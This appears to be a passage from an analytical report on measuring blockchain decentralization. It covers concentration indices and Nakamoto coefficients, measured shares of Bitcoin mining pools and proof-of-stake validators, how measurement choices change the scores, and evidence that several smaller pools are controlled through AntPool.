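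If one entity holds more than half of the total, its squared share alone pushes the HHI above 0.25, which keeps the effective number, 1/HHI, below 4. An effective number of 4 or more therefore rules out a majority holder. A value below 4 does not prove that there is one, since three equal holders have an effective number of 3 and none of them has a majority. More generally, if k entities together hold more than half, their squared shares add up to more than 0.25/k, so 1/HHI is less than 4k. The majority coefficient is therefore always greater than a quarter of the effective number by HHI. For example, an effective number of 40 guarantees a coefficient of at least 11.

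An average over all the shares cannot replace a count of the entities needed to pass a threshold. Suppose one entity holds 51 per cent and 49 others hold 1 per cent each. If the largest share falls to 49 per cent and two new entities take 1 per cent each, the largest holder loses majority control and the majority coefficient rises from 1 to 3. The effective number rises only from 3.8 to 4.1 by HHI and from 13.5 to 14.9 by entropy, so someone who watched only these averages could easily overlook the loss of control.

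But the averages respond to changes that don't affect the coefficient. If the two entities with 15 per cent in the worked example have the same owner, the majority coefficient is still 2, but the effective number falls from 4.3 to 3.6 by HHI and from 5.5 to 4.4 by entropy. Merging shares a and b always adds 2ab to the HHI, so the size of the fall reflects the size of the merging entities. The averages also distinguish the worked example from the chain with miners of 26 and 25 per cent and 49 miners of 1 per cent. Both have a coefficient of 2, but the chain with the small miners has effective numbers of 7.4 by HHI and 19.2 by entropy. That difference matters to someone worried about a large minority miner, or about who will be left if the largest two fail, but finding how many parties must collude still requires the coefficient.

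### Allowing for similarity

All of these indices treat two participants as either the same or entirely separate. If two entities have different owners but rent machines from the same host, an analyst must either merge them, which overstates their connection, or count them separately, which ignores it.

Leinster and Cobbold dealt with a similar difficulty in ecology, where the usual indices give six species of barnacle the same diversity as six dramatically different species. They assign every pair of species a similarity between 0, for nothing in common, and 1, for identical. The similarities form a table Z, in which Zᵢⱼ is the similarity of species i and j, and each species has a similarity of 1 with itself. For order 2 their measure is

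D = 1/(pᵀZp)

where pᵀZp stands for the sum of pᵢZᵢⱼpⱼ over all i and j. This sum is the average similarity of two individuals picked at random. If different species have nothing in common, only the squared shares remain and the formula becomes 1/HHI.

The formula becomes simple when n members have equal shares of 1/n and every pair has the same similarity, ρ (the Greek letter rho). The sum has n terms in which a member meets itself, each equal to 1/n², and n(n − 1) terms in which two different members meet, each equal to ρ/n². It therefore comes to (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and the effective number is its reciprocal:

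D = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With seven members and ρ = 0.5, this is 7/(1 + 6 × 0.5) = 7/4 = 1.75, so the seven count as fewer than two independent members. The choice of order does not affect this result, because every member is equally similar to the rest.

| Equal members | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 1.07 |
| 7 | 4.4 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| 15 | 6.3 | 1.88 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.11 |

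The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many members join. At a similarity of 0.5, going from seven members to 100 raises it by less than 0.25, whereas keeping seven members and reducing the similarity to 0.1 raises it by more than 2.5. By this measure, a group of similar members gains more from adding different members than from adding more similar ones.

The full formula also handles unequal shares. Suppose again that one host serves the holders of 15, 15, 10, 10 and 5 per cent in the worked example. If the analyst gives each pair of these customers a similarity of 0.5, the effective number falls from 4.3 to 2.9. At a similarity of 1 it falls to 2.2, the same as if the five were merged into one entity with 55 per cent. Leinster and Cobbold say that merging identical members should not change a measure's result.

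The result then depends on the similarities, which have to come from evidence or judgement. When Leinster and Cobbold compared butterflies in the canopy and understorey of a rainforest in Ecuador, they gave different species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, a figure they admit they chose arbitrarily. From their data, the order-2 effective numbers are 3.7 for the canopy and 3.2 for the understorey if the species have nothing in common. With the similarities included, the canopy falls to 2.4, below the understorey at 2.8, because most of the canopy butterflies belong to one genus.

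Leinster and Cobbold answer the charge of subjectivity by saying that diversity is itself subjective, since it depends on which characteristics matter to the person measuring it. Two communities can differ in their genes and still do the same things. Part of this reply applies to security. A group of companies may use similar hosting but answer to different governments, and an analyst can reasonably calculate a separate figure for each threat. But once the analyst has chosen a threat, whether a single event would affect two companies is a question of fact, so an arbitrary similarity of 0.5 can be wrong. Leaving the similarities out doesn't avoid the problem, because that amounts to setting them all to zero and usually makes the group look more diverse than it is.

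Similarity is also not the probability that two parties will be compromised together. Two companies with a similarity of 0.5 might share half their software, and that half might have no serious flaw or one that gives an attacker full control of both. The probability also depends on how likely each company is to be compromised at all, which the table Z does not include.

Even correct probabilities for every pair of keyholders do not determine the chance that k of n are compromised. Suppose that each of three keyholders has a one-in-two chance of being compromised and each pair has a one-in-four chance of being compromised together. The chance that all three are compromised can still be anything from zero to one in four, depending on how the causes overlap. An average over pairs can also hide such differences. In a 5-of-7 arrangement where five keyholders depend entirely on one supplier and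 the other two are independent, the effective number is 49/27, or about 1.8. This is almost the same as for seven keyholders with a uniform pairwise similarity of 0.5. But an attacker who takes over the supplier has the five keys needed to authorise anything, while a uniform similarity of 0.5 does not imply that such a supplier exists.

### Antitrust bands

An advantage of the HHI over the other indices is that competition authorities have published levels for interpreting it. Ovezik and colleagues quote three bands from the US agencies' 2010 merger guidelines, on the scale that runs to 10,000. Markets below 1,500 are unconcentrated, those between 1,500 and 2,500 are moderately concentrated, and those above 2,500 are highly concentrated. The guidelines that replaced these in December 2023 lowered the threshold for high concentration to 1,800. An HHI of 1,500 corresponds to 6.7 equal firms,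 1,800 to 5.6 and 2,500 to 4.

The worked example has an HHI of 2,300, so it is moderately concentrated under the 2010 bands and highly concentrated under the 2023 guidelines. Ovezik and colleagues suggest that researchers could develop similar bands for blockchains, but they could not simply copy the agencies' bands. The agencies assess whether a merger would reduce competition so much that firms could raise prices or treat customers worse. A validator with more than a third of the stake can stop Ethereum from finalising blocks, whereas passing a third of a market has no special effect on prices.

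A proof-of-stake chain on which one entity has 37 per cent of the stake and 63 others have 1 per cent each has an HHI of 1,432. This is unconcentrated by the 2010 bands, yet the largest entity can halt the chain alone. The bands can also mislead in the other direction. Three independent keyholders with one key each have an HHI of 3,333, well into the highly concentrated range, but if all three must approve an action, a thief has to compromise all three.

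Bands for security would have to be based on the control threshold. An HHI of 2,500 or less means that no single holder has more than half, so the top cutoff in the 2010 bands happens to be useful for assessing majority attacks. Ruling out a single holder with more than a third requires an HHI of 1,111 or less.

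## Measured shares in mining and staking

These measures require a list of entities and each one's share of power. Most researchers start with the names that participants give themselves. Mining pools usually leave a text tag in the blocks they produce, so a pool's share of blocks over several weeks approximates its share of mining power. Proof-of-stake chains keep a public register of validators and their deposits.

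### Bitcoin's largest pools

Gencer, Basu and colleagues (2018), in *Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum Networks*, calculated each miner's weekly share of the blocks on both chains for ten months from July 2016. They merged names that clearly belonged to one operator, such as DwarfPool1 and DwarfPool2, and attributed each unnamed Bitcoin block (1.8% of the total) to a different miner. On average, four miners had more than 53% of Bitcoin's mining power and three had 61% of Ethereum's, which still used proof of work. On the curves that best fit the data, each Bitcoin miner had about 17% less power than the next larger one, and each Ethereum miner about 26% less. The ranking was also stable, with only two miners ever in first place on Bitcoin and three on Ethereum.

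Gencer and colleagues concluded that a vote among 20 members could be more decentralized than mining and use far fewer resources. If the 20 were equal and independent, a majority would take 11 of them, rather than three or four miners. But someone has to choose the members, and in a Hacking Distributed blog post about the study, *Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum*, they admit that it is hard to select 20 fairly while letting anyone take part.

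*Measuring Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum using Multiple Metrics and Granularities* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2021) covers the whole of 2019, with 54,231 Bitcoin blocks and about 2.2 million Ethereum blocks. It calculates the Nakamoto coefficient for every day, week and month, using a threshold of 51%. The coefficient was mostly 4 or 5 for Bitcoin and 2 or 3 for Ethereum. Bitcoin's daily coefficient sometimes exceeded 35 early in the year because the method counted every address paid by a block as a separate producer, not because mining had suddenly dispersed. Two blocks on 14 January, for instance, each paid more than 80 addresses.

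Concentration rose sharply after 2022. b10c's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025), a post by an open-source developer, averages each pool's share over 31 days and adds up the largest shares. mainnet.observer's *Mining Centralization Index* charts the same sums daily. The table combines b10c's figures with majority coefficients derived from them or from other studies.

| Period | Top two pools | Top six pools | Majority coefficient |
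|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Under 30% | Under 65% | At least 4 |
| 2019 to 2022 | About 35% | About 75% | Mostly 4 or 5 |
| December 2023 | Over 55% | 90% | 2 |
| April 2025 | About 50% | 79% to 84% | 2 or 3 |

If the two largest mining pools together had less than 30% in May 2017, the second and third largest each had less than 15%. The top three therefore had less than 45%, and a majority required at least four pools. The coefficient for 2019 to 2022 comes from Lin and colleagues and from Sultanik and colleagues. The latter found that a majority still required four pools in 2022.

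For April 2025, b10c lists Foundry with 30%, AntPool with 19%, ViaBTC with 14.5%, F2Pool with 10% and MARA Pool with 5%. The sixth pool cannot be larger than the fifth, so the top six had between 78.5% and 83.5%. b10c puts the top two at over 50%, which gives a majority coefficient of 2, but their rounded shares add up to 49%, which gives 3. Over 31 days, chance alone typically moves the combined block share of two pools this size by about three quarters of a percentage point, which is enough to change the coefficient. The effective number of pools by HHI is about 6 either way.

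Judged by the names pools declare, mining was less concentrated in April 2025 than in December 2023, but more concentrated than from 2019 to 2022. b10c also gives six pools a combined share of more than 95%, but that figure counts several smaller pools as part of AntPool.

Foundry accounts for much of the change. It mined its first blocks at the end of 2020, became the largest pool about a year later with roughly 17% of the mining power, and reached 30% by January 2023. A new pool can therefore overtake established ones quickly, but in this case the largest pool ended up with a bigger share than before.

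Smaller pools have meanwhile lost share or closed. In October 2026 Binance announced that it would shut its mining pool on 10 November (The Block, *Binance to shut down mining pool, cloud mining and related services*, 2026). The pool once had more than 2% of Bitcoin's mining power. In the week before it closed, it found one of about 925 blocks, according to *币安比特币矿池一周仅挖出一个区块 即将停止运营* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. The article suggests that the pool's remaining miners may add to the already large shares of Foundry, AntPool and F2Pool.

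### Stake on Ethereum and other chains

For proof of stake, Sultanik and colleagues compiled halting coefficients, which use a threshold of a third of the stake, for nine chains on 25 August 2021. Motepalli and Jacobsen did the same for ten chains on 14 December 2023 and added finalising coefficients, which use a threshold of two thirds. The table below gives all nine earlier results and seven of the later ones, with the number of validators in brackets.

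| Chain | Halting coefficient, August 2021 | Halting coefficient, December 2023 | Finalising coefficient, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avalanche | 25 (of 1,041) | – | – |
| Solana | 19 (of 876) | – | – |
| Ethereum | 12 (of 219,182) | – | – |
| THORChain | 11 (of 38) | – | – |
| Terra | 8 (of 130) | – | – |
| Cosmos | 6 (of 125) | 7 (of 180) | 24 |
| Binance's chain | 5 (of 21) | 8 (of 57) | 16 |
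| Fantom | 3 (of 46) | – | – |
| Polygon | 2 (of 100) | 4 (of 105) | 11 |
| Aptos | – | 18 (of 144) | 38 |
| Sui | – | 14 (of 106) | 35 |
| Celestia | – | 5 (of 174) | 15 |
| Injective | – | 5 (of 60) | 18 |

Chains with more validators do not reliably have higher Nakamoto coefficients. Celestia had almost three times as many validators as Injective, but on each chain five validators held a third of the stake. THORChain, with 38 validators, had nearly the same coefficient as Ethereum, with 219,182. This was so even though Ethereum's coefficient of 12 counts nodes separately, and those 12 nodes had only four owners.

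Binance's chain improved less than it appears to in the table, because only the 2021 figure counts Binance's own validators as one. Without that adjustment, the figure rises from 7 to 8.

By December 2023 Ethereum had more than 800,000 validators, and Lido, its largest staking pool, accounted for about 32.7% of them. Motepalli and Jacobsen conclude that this effectively reduced the halting coefficient to one. Strictly, the coefficient was two, because Lido needed another entity with about 0.7% to reach a third. By either count, the number of stakers needed to halt Ethereum had fallen since 2021, even though the number of validators had almost quadrupled.

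Bitmine, a company that accumulates ether as an investment, has since become a new kind of large staker. At the end of September 2026, 43.8 million ether was staked, nearly 36% of the supply, according to The Block's *Ethereum staking hits record as yields fall and Solana activity grows* (2026). Bitmine had staked 5.07 million of it (about 11.6%), up from 410,000 the previous December. It would take three stakers of that size to stop Ethereum from finalising blocks. To reach a third of the total alone by adding new stake, Bitmine would need another 14.3 million ether, because each deposit also enlarges the total.

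Solana's stake was also at a record 440.5 million coins, or 69% of the supply. An attacker would have to control a third of that stake, about 147 million coins, but the total doesn't show how many entities hold that amount between them.

### Why shares concentrate

Small miners join pools mainly because mining alone rarely pays. The independent miners counted in EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (2026) together found 41 blocks by 28 November. At Bitcoin's usual 144 blocks a day, that is about one block in 1,200, or one every eight days for the whole group. Twelve of the 41 came in November.

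Miners who want a steady income get most of the benefit from joining any pool of moderate size, so that wish does not explain why a pool should grow to 30% of the mining power. A pool with 1% of the power expects about 43 blocks a month, and luck typically moves that number by 15% up or down. The typical swing is 7% for a pool with 5% of the power and 3% for one with 30%.

Economies of scale favour the largest pools more clearly, especially among pools that pay miners a fixed sum for each unit of work. At a 5% fee and before other costs, a pool with 30% of the mining power takes about three weeks to collect Rosenfeld's reserve of 46 block rewards, while a pool with 1% takes 21 months.

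Large miners may also waste less work. When two miners find a block at nearly the same time, the network keeps one and discards the other. Gencer and colleagues found that the four largest miners on each chain generally lost fewer blocks this way than expected from their share of mining power. The advantage was small on Bitcoin, where the network discarded less than 1% of blocks, and the estimate is rough because it is based on 124 discarded blocks.

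Unpredictable income is a weaker reason to pool on Ethereum. The Block reports that newly issued ether makes up more than 96% of the staking yield, and validators earn most of it by voting at regular intervals rather than by winning the chance to propose a block. The cost of equipment matters more. At the average yield of 2.63%, the minimum deposit of 32 ether earns about 0.84 ether a year, from which a home staker must pay for a computer and a reliable connection. A company can spread such costs by running many validators on the same machine.

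Unlike staking alone, Lido also gives depositors a token called stETH, which represents their ether and its rewards. They can sell the token or use it as collateral while the ether remains staked. A liquid staking token like this is more useful when more traders and lenders accept it, and they are more likely to accept one that many people already hold. The largest such token therefore has an advantage that keeps growing with its size, whereas a mining pool's advantage from steadier income soon levels off.

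Many coin owners who delegate their stake can't judge an operator's competence and may choose a familiar name or one near the top of the list of validators. Exchanges such as Coinbase have a similar advantage because they already hold their customers' coins. Large validators are also a safer choice on chains with a fixed number of validator places, such as Axelar and Celo, because a validator that falls below the cutoff earns nothing for its delegators.

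Staking rewards in proportion to stake leave shares unchanged if everyone earns the same rate and reinvests the rewards. They do widen the gap in coins between large and small holders, and critics often say that staking makes the rich richer. Greater concentration of shares has to come from something else, such as lower costs, new deposits or small holders spending their rewards.

Motepalli and Jacobsen propose to reduce concentration by giving each validator voting weight in proportion to the square root of its stake. On their data, this would raise the halting coefficient of Cosmos from 7 to 21 and double the average across the ten chains. But an owner of 100 coins, who would have a weight of 10 with one validator, could get a weight of 20 by splitting the coins equally among four. The proposal therefore works only if splitting is expensive, and Motepalli and Jacobsen acknowledge that nobody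 has yet found a good way to ensure that.

### Whether a pool acts as one

All these figures treat a pool as a single entity, although its members own the machines or coins. Miners can object that they would leave a pool that misbehaved, and they can do so without switching off their machines. Some did leave GHash.io in 2014 as it neared half of Bitcoin's mining power.

Despite those departures, GHash.io passed half of Bitcoin's mining power that June. Gencer and colleagues count three occasions on which miners exceeded 51%, and note that the members did not disband the pool. Their post on Hacking Distributed says that most members cannot detect abuses such as the exclusion of particular transactions. It also argues that members who helped produce a block were acting as one with the pool at that moment, whatever they might have done later. This evidence shows that members tolerate a very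 large pool, but not that they would stay with one that was openly rewriting the ledger, which would threaten the value of their own coins and equipment.

The protection pool members provide depends on how long the attack takes. A pool can immediately leave a transaction out of its own blocks. If it has 40% of the mining power, the sender waits about 17 minutes on average for another miner's block instead of 10, a minor delay that doesn't stop the transaction from going through.

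Reversing a payment is more serious, and a pool could do it before its members noticed. b10c cites a chance of about 50% that a pool with 40% of the power could reverse a payment after six blocks. This is much higher than the 9% for a miner who starts six blocks behind, because the pool mines its secret chain while the six public blocks are being added. With 40% of the power diverted, those blocks take about 100 minutes. The pool would publish nothing during that time, but outsiders would have little reason for alarm, because a pool of that size finds none of six consecutive blocks about 5% of the time anyway. The pool's members could find out sooner, because each job specifies which block to build on, but they would have to compare it with the public chain.

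Long-lasting censorship is harder to hide. A majority pool would have to keep discarding other miners' blocks that contained the forbidden transactions. If a pool with 51% rejected all other miners' blocks, it would discard about 70 a day, whereas Gencer and colleagues found 124 discarded blocks in almost a year. Members would have time to notice and leave, and the attack would end once the pool lost its majority. The majority coefficient is therefore a better guide to a quick theft than to months of censorship, which also needs the pool's members to keep cooperating.

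People who stake through a pool have fewer ways to react than miners do. Ethereum limits how many validators can leave at a time, so owners cannot withdraw their stake as quickly as miners can redirect their machines. A holder of stETH can sell the token at once, but the buyer just takes over the claim, and the ether stays with the same operators.

Lido divides its stake among many operators, each of which runs its own validators and holds the keys that sign their votes. According to the project's description of itself in Blockworks' *Lido Token Transparency Filing*, holders of a separate token, LDO, govern Lido. They vote on the blockchain and also use a faster procedure, Easy Track, in which motions pass unless enough holders object. LDO holders can remove an operator from the set they have approved, but the operator still controls its validators' votes until those validators leave the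 chain. Some newer deposits are outside this arrangement because Lido also lets institutions set up staking vaults with their own terms.

The project claims in the filing that no single person or entity can control Lido. Checking this would require separately counting the fewest LDO holders who could together win a vote.

Suppose that 30 independent operators had each run an equal part of Lido's 32.7% share in December 2023. To halt Ethereum immediately through Lido, an attacker would have needed all 30 to stop voting, plus a little stake from elsewhere. Controlling the LDO vote would not have given the attacker any signing keys, but over a longer period the attacker could have used that vote to replace the operators. The relevant count over that period would therefore be the smallest number of LDO holders who could carry a vote.

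## How measurement choices change the score

Analysts must make several decisions before they can calculate a coefficient or an index. *SoK: Measuring Blockchain Decentralization* (Ovezik et al.) reviewed 20 studies of real blockchains and found that researchers made these decisions in many different ways, often without giving reasons. The choices could have legal consequences. A US bill cited in the survey proposed to class a coin as a security if a single entity controlled more than 20% of its supply. If two addresses each held 11%, the coin's classification would depend on whether the analyst knew that they had the same owner.

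### The steps before the formula

The analyst first picks a resource, usually the blocks that participants produce or the coins they hold, and then clusters the addresses or blocks by owner. To estimate mining power from blocks, the analyst must also choose a time window. A small miner may be active throughout the window and find no blocks, so the analyst must separately decide who belongs to the population. Some analysts also apply a cut-off, such as keeping only the 100 richest addresses. The table gives the main recommendations of Ovezik and colleagues and the number of relevant studies that had already followed each one.

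| Decision | Recommendation | Studies that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | For block production, count blocks, not rewards | 13 of 15 |
| Clustering | Use public labels to link addresses to owners | 5 of 20 |
| Window for estimating shares | At least seven days | 12 of 15 |
| Population | Include anyone active in a somewhat longer window | 0 of 15 |
| Cut-off for block producers | None | 12 of 15 |
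| Cut-off for coin holders | Leave out addresses that cannot afford a transaction fee | 2 of 7 |
| Metric for block production | Nakamoto coefficient or HHI | 9 of 15 |

Counting blocks is a better guide than counting rewards because the rules for rewards differ between chains and change over time. A minimum cut-off makes no sense for block producers, since anyone who produces a block is active by definition, but it is more reasonable for coin holdings because many addresses hold amounts too small to spend.

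Ovezik and colleagues counted 14 of the 20 studies as doing no clustering. The true number may be lower, because they assumed that a study had skipped this step if it didn't mention it. To see how much clustering matters, they calculated the HHI of Bitcoin holdings with and without labels for known owners, such as exchanges. The two results were the same until 2016, after which the labelled data showed more concentration. The earlier results probably matched because older data lacked labels, so clustering may still have mattered in those years.

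The choice of population strongly affected the Gini coefficient of Bitcoin's weekly block production. One calculation included only miners who found a block that week, while the other included every miner who found one between 2018 and 2024. The first left out unlucky miners, and the second included miners who had stopped years before. As a rule of thumb, Ovezik and colleagues suggest a population window twice as long as the window for estimating shares, although they used the whole history in their own analysis.

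Cut-offs can even reverse a trend. Ovezik and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient of Bitcoin holdings over time with several cut-offs and compared the results using rank correlation, which is 1 if two series always rise and fall together and −1 if they always move in opposite directions. The correlation between the coefficients for the top 100 and the top 500 addresses was only 0.17. Between the top 1,000 and all holders it was −0.93, so inequality among the richest 1,000 tended to be lowest when inequality among all holders was highest. An analyst could therefore choose a cut-off to get the desired trend. Leaving out only the addresses that held too little to pay a transaction fee gave almost exactly the same trend as including all holders.

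### Estimating mining power from blocks

A miner with 20% of the mining power rarely finds exactly 20% of a day's blocks, because chance affects who finds each block. *Statistical Confidence in Mining Power Estimates for PoW Blockchains* (Milad, Karakostas and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of whether a Nakamoto coefficient could be the result of chance.

Suppose Bitcoin's four largest miners find 77 of the 144 blocks in a day, or 53%, and the largest three find less than half. The usual method gives a coefficient of 4. But if the four had exactly half of the mining power, they would still find 77 or more blocks on about 23% of days, so the result is weak evidence of a majority. Milad and colleagues usually require this probability to be no more than 5%. To meet that limit, the four miners would need 83 blocks in a day, or 58%. They would need about 52.7% over a week and about 51.3% over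 30 days.

The test covered five proof-of-work chains, with data from 2018 to as late as 2023. Bitcoin's coefficient failed more than half of the tests that used one day of blocks, but passed about 80% of those that used seven. Ethereum, which still used proof of work and produced more than 6,000 blocks a day, passed about 90% even with a single day's data. No chain passed every test with a month of data. This is understandable, because when a group has close to half of the power, even a long record may not show whether it has a majority.

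Milad and colleagues would prefer researchers to report a range of plausible coefficients. They "reluctantly" recommend a window of at least seven days for those who report a single number. Srinivasan and Lee's original article used one day of data to calculate a coefficient of 5 for Bitcoin mining, and the test could not rule out 4. For Bitcoin Cash, a smaller chain that split from Bitcoin, the usual method gave 2 on each of the first seven days of 2019, but on three of those days it was also plausible that a single miner held a majority.

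Milad and colleagues also conclude that the usual estimates consistently understate centralization. They base this on their ranges for two weeks of January 2019, which, with the 5% limit, often extend below the usual estimate but never above it. But with a stricter limit of 0.1%, Bitcoin's range extends above the estimate on five of the 14 days. The conclusion is doubtful even with the 5% limit. If the top four miners are the largest group that fails the test, they may have no more than half of the power, in which case the true coefficient is at least 5. The code in the paper would still set the top of the range at 4. Bitcoin failed most of the daily tests, so its corrected daily ranges would usually extend above the estimate too.

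A longer window reduces the effect of luck but can hide a brief majority. A pool with 60% of the mining power for one day and 30% for the next six averages only 34% over the week, even though one day is long enough to reverse a payment. Weekly figures are better for following trends than for warning of an attack.

### One token with an HHI from 109 to 2,336

The ledger records coin balances, so analysts don't have to estimate them, but they still have to decide which ones to count. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (Liu, Ji and Lin, 2026) studied two Ethereum tokens over the same 90 days from March to June 2026. LINK is the token of the data service Chainlink, and UNI holders vote on the rules of the Uniswap exchange. The table shows the HHI of UNI balances under different choices, with the corresponding effective numbers.

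| UNI addresses counted | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| All with a positive balance | 872 | 11.5 |
| The same, with labelled addresses merged by owner | 962 | 10.4 |
| All except the burn address | 949 | 10.5 |
| All except the burn address and the issuer's | 109 | 92 |
| Only those active in the 90 days | 2,336 | 4.3 |

About 11% of UNI is at a burn address, where nobody can spend it, and contracts belonging to the issuer hold another 28%. Leaving both out makes ownership look eight times less concentrated. Counting only active addresses makes it look more concentrated, because only 4% of holders moved any UNI during the 90 days, and large treasury and routing contracts dominate that group. UNI could be either unconcentrated or highly concentrated under the 2023 US merger guidelines, depending on which addresses are counted.

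Liu and colleagues attribute the range to four choices. Only two of them, whether to include inactive holders and which special addresses to leave out, produce its extremes. The third, merging addresses with the same owner, had little effect on UNI but raised the HHI of LINK from 135 to 562, mainly because Chainlink keeps its reserve in seven wallets of equal size. The fourth, the period over which to add up transfers, affects the concentration of transfers but not of balances. The HHI of LINK transfers was 421 when averaged over separate weeks and 230 when calculated from all 90 days together.

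With all holders included, the Gini coefficient was 0.990 for LINK and 0.998 for UNI, and these choices changed it by less than 0.003. The list has hundreds of thousands of tiny balances, so merging a few large ones barely affects the coefficient.

Liu and colleagues argue that researchers cannot tell from the data which choices are right, and so should report a range and list the choices behind it. That would make studies easier to compare. But the values of 109 and 2,336 describe different groups of holders, so the range is not a margin of error like the one for mining power. Someone with a definite question can often rule out some of the values. For example, a study of voting power should leave out burned tokens, because nobody can vote with them.

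The Nakamoto coefficient for UNI votes depends on whether it includes addresses that cannot vote. A vote needs a quorum of 40 million UNI. One address holds that much, so counting every address gives a coefficient of 1. That address belongs to a contract that carries out decisions and cannot vote, and excluding such addresses raises the coefficient to 2. Liu and colleagues conclude that two addresses acting together could change Uniswap's rules. But a quorum is only a minimum turnout, so other holders could still outvote them.

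A programming error also changed one result. Standard network software may keep only the latest transfer between two addresses instead of adding them up. In an early draft, this discarded about 85% of the volume among the most active addresses, and Liu and colleagues wrote that the addresses at the centre of LINK's transfers held almost no LINK. After they corrected the calculation, that group had the highest typical balance. The error went unnoticed through several rounds of review because the address and connection counts were still correct.

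### Whether the metrics agree

Once the shares are settled, the analyst has to choose a metric. Ovezik and colleagues tested whether seven metrics measure the same thing using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain why several measurements rise and fall together. For example, if pupils who do well in algebra also tend to do well in geometry, a single factor such as mathematical ability may explain both marks.

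Ovezik and colleagues calculated seven metrics weekly for Bitcoin, Litecoin, Cardano, Tezos and Ethereum, treating Ethereum before and after its switch to proof of stake as two systems. The metrics were the number of block producers, the Gini coefficient, the HHI, entropy, the combined share of the top three producers, and the Nakamoto coefficients for a half and a third of the blocks. On the three proof-of-work systems, the number of producers behaved differently from the other metrics. On Bitcoin, more miners did not mean that the largest ones had less power. The number of producers had a correlation of about zero with both the HHI and the Nakamoto coefficient, while those two had a correlation of 0.93 with each other (counting a fall in the HHI as a rise in decentralization).

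On the three proof-of-stake systems, a single factor accounted for all seven metrics. Ovezik and colleagues suggest that proof of stake may be better at turning wider participation into decentralization, perhaps because mining has greater economies of scale.

The individual correlations support this clearly only for Cardano, where the number of producers had a correlation of about 0.9 with every other metric. On Tezos, the number of producers had a correlation of −0.08 with the HHI. On Ethereum after the switch, it had a correlation of 0.98 with the Gini coefficient but only 0.31 with the Nakamoto coefficient. The method may partly explain the link with the Gini coefficient. The population included everyone who had ever produced a block, so in a week with more active producers, fewer members of the population had zero blocks, which tends to lower the Gini coefficient.

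Ju and colleagues compared the number of block producers with entropy and also found a weak correlation on Bitcoin (0.29). The correlation was 0.99 on Ronin, a blockchain used mainly for games, whose validators all produce blocks equally. But the company that runs Ronin decides who may become a validator, so even a perfect correlation would not show that the validators are independent of the company.

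Researchers disagree about which metric to prefer. For block production, Ovezik and colleagues recommend the Nakamoto coefficient because it counts the parties who would have to cooperate in an attack. They would set the threshold at a third for chains that need two thirds of participants to be honest. They also recommend the HHI, partly because it is easier to interpret, but not entropy, which can hide a majority holder. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025), a companion paper to the study by Ju and colleagues, recommends using several metrics, or entropy if only one can be used, because entropy reflects both the number of participants and how evenly they share power. Entropy is useful for following a whole system over time, but the coefficient is better for judging whether a few parties could take control.

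### Everyone outside the smallest controlling group

When Ju and colleagues removed the smallest group holding a majority from the data for seven chains, the correlation between the Nakamoto coefficients before and after the removal was below 0.1 on three chains and between 0.60 and 0.97 on the other four. The coefficient therefore leaves out more about the remaining participants on some chains than on others. A correlation can also be low because the coefficient takes only whole numbers and may barely change from day to day.

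The simulations represent a fault or attack that takes the largest participants offline. If those participants conspire instead, they stay on the network and control it, and how the others divide the remaining power makes little difference. An analyst who wants to know whether a system could survive losing its largest participants could also publish the coefficient for those that remain.

### The lack of a true value

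Researchers can check a method for estimating mining power on a simulated chain where they have set each miner's share, but to check a decentralization metric this way, they would first have to agree on how decentralized the simulated chain was. Ovezik and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no ground truth with which to validate metrics", so they have to justify their choice of metrics by argument.

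A system can count as either centralized or decentralized, depending on which part of it the definition covers. Szeląg and colleagues point out that federated learning, in which many devices train a shared AI model on their own data, is often described as decentralized because the data stay on the devices. But in its basic form, every device sends its updates to one central server, so a network engineer would call it centralized. A single score for the whole system would have to give more weight to either where the data are stored or how the network is structured.

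Agreement between metrics does not solve this problem. Factor analysis can show that the metrics have something in common, but not what it is. Ovezik and colleagues interpret the single factor for the proof-of-stake systems as decentralization because researchers had chosen the metrics to measure it. Testing whether low scores predict attacks or outages would provide independent evidence, but none of these studies does so. All seven metrics also start from the same list of entities, so if two large pools secretly have the same owner, the metrics can agree and still all be wrong.

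## Common control behind separate names

The best-documented case of suspected common control involves AntPool, the Bitcoin mining pool of the machine maker Bitmain, and about ten smaller pools. mainnet.observer's *AntPool & Friends* describes the smaller ones as proxy pools, which pass AntPool's mining jobs to their own miners instead of composing blocks themselves. Many still put their own tags and payout addresses in the blocks, so nobody can tell from a block who composed it, and the declared shares count each pool separately.

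### Rewards spent together

Some of the earliest clues to common control came from payments. A Bitcoin transaction can spend coins from several addresses at once, but it needs a valid signature for each. When one transaction spends rewards from different pools, a single party probably holds all the keys, although separate owners can also arrange to sign together.

TheEnergyMag's *These Pools Are Consolidating Bitcoin Rewards with Antpool* (2023) found that ten of the 15 largest pools sent their rewards to the same address. In March 2022 AntPool was the only pool doing so. Binance Pool and Ultimus Pool joined it in April, and seven more pools had followed by the end of 2023.

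The article attributes this to a backer financing the pools' daily payouts. All ten pools promised miners a fixed sum for each unit of work, which requires as large a reserve at a small pool as at a big one. A backer could cover the shortfall on days when a pool earned less than it owed, and collect the block rewards in return. Braiins, the last of the ten to join, had just announced a switch to fixed payments. TheEnergyMag thought it "reasonable to believe" that the backer was AntPool or another company linked to Bitmain, but could not identify the backer.

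In April 2024, a developer known as Mononaut traced the rewards of at least nine pools, which together had 47% of Bitcoin's mining power, to one custodian, according to a post quoted by ForkLog. A custodian holds coins for others. The Defiant's *Single Entity Controls Keys to Nearly 50% of All Newly Mined Bitcoin* reports that Mononaut thought the pools had probably outsourced storing their coins and paying miners.

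A custodian with the keys to 47% of new coins could steal or freeze a great deal of miners' income, but the keys don't let it choose what goes into blocks. F2Pool's rewards went to the same custodian, yet F2Pool runs its own nodes and composes its own blocks. An analyst who grouped pools by payments alone would wrongly count F2Pool's mining power as part of AntPool's.

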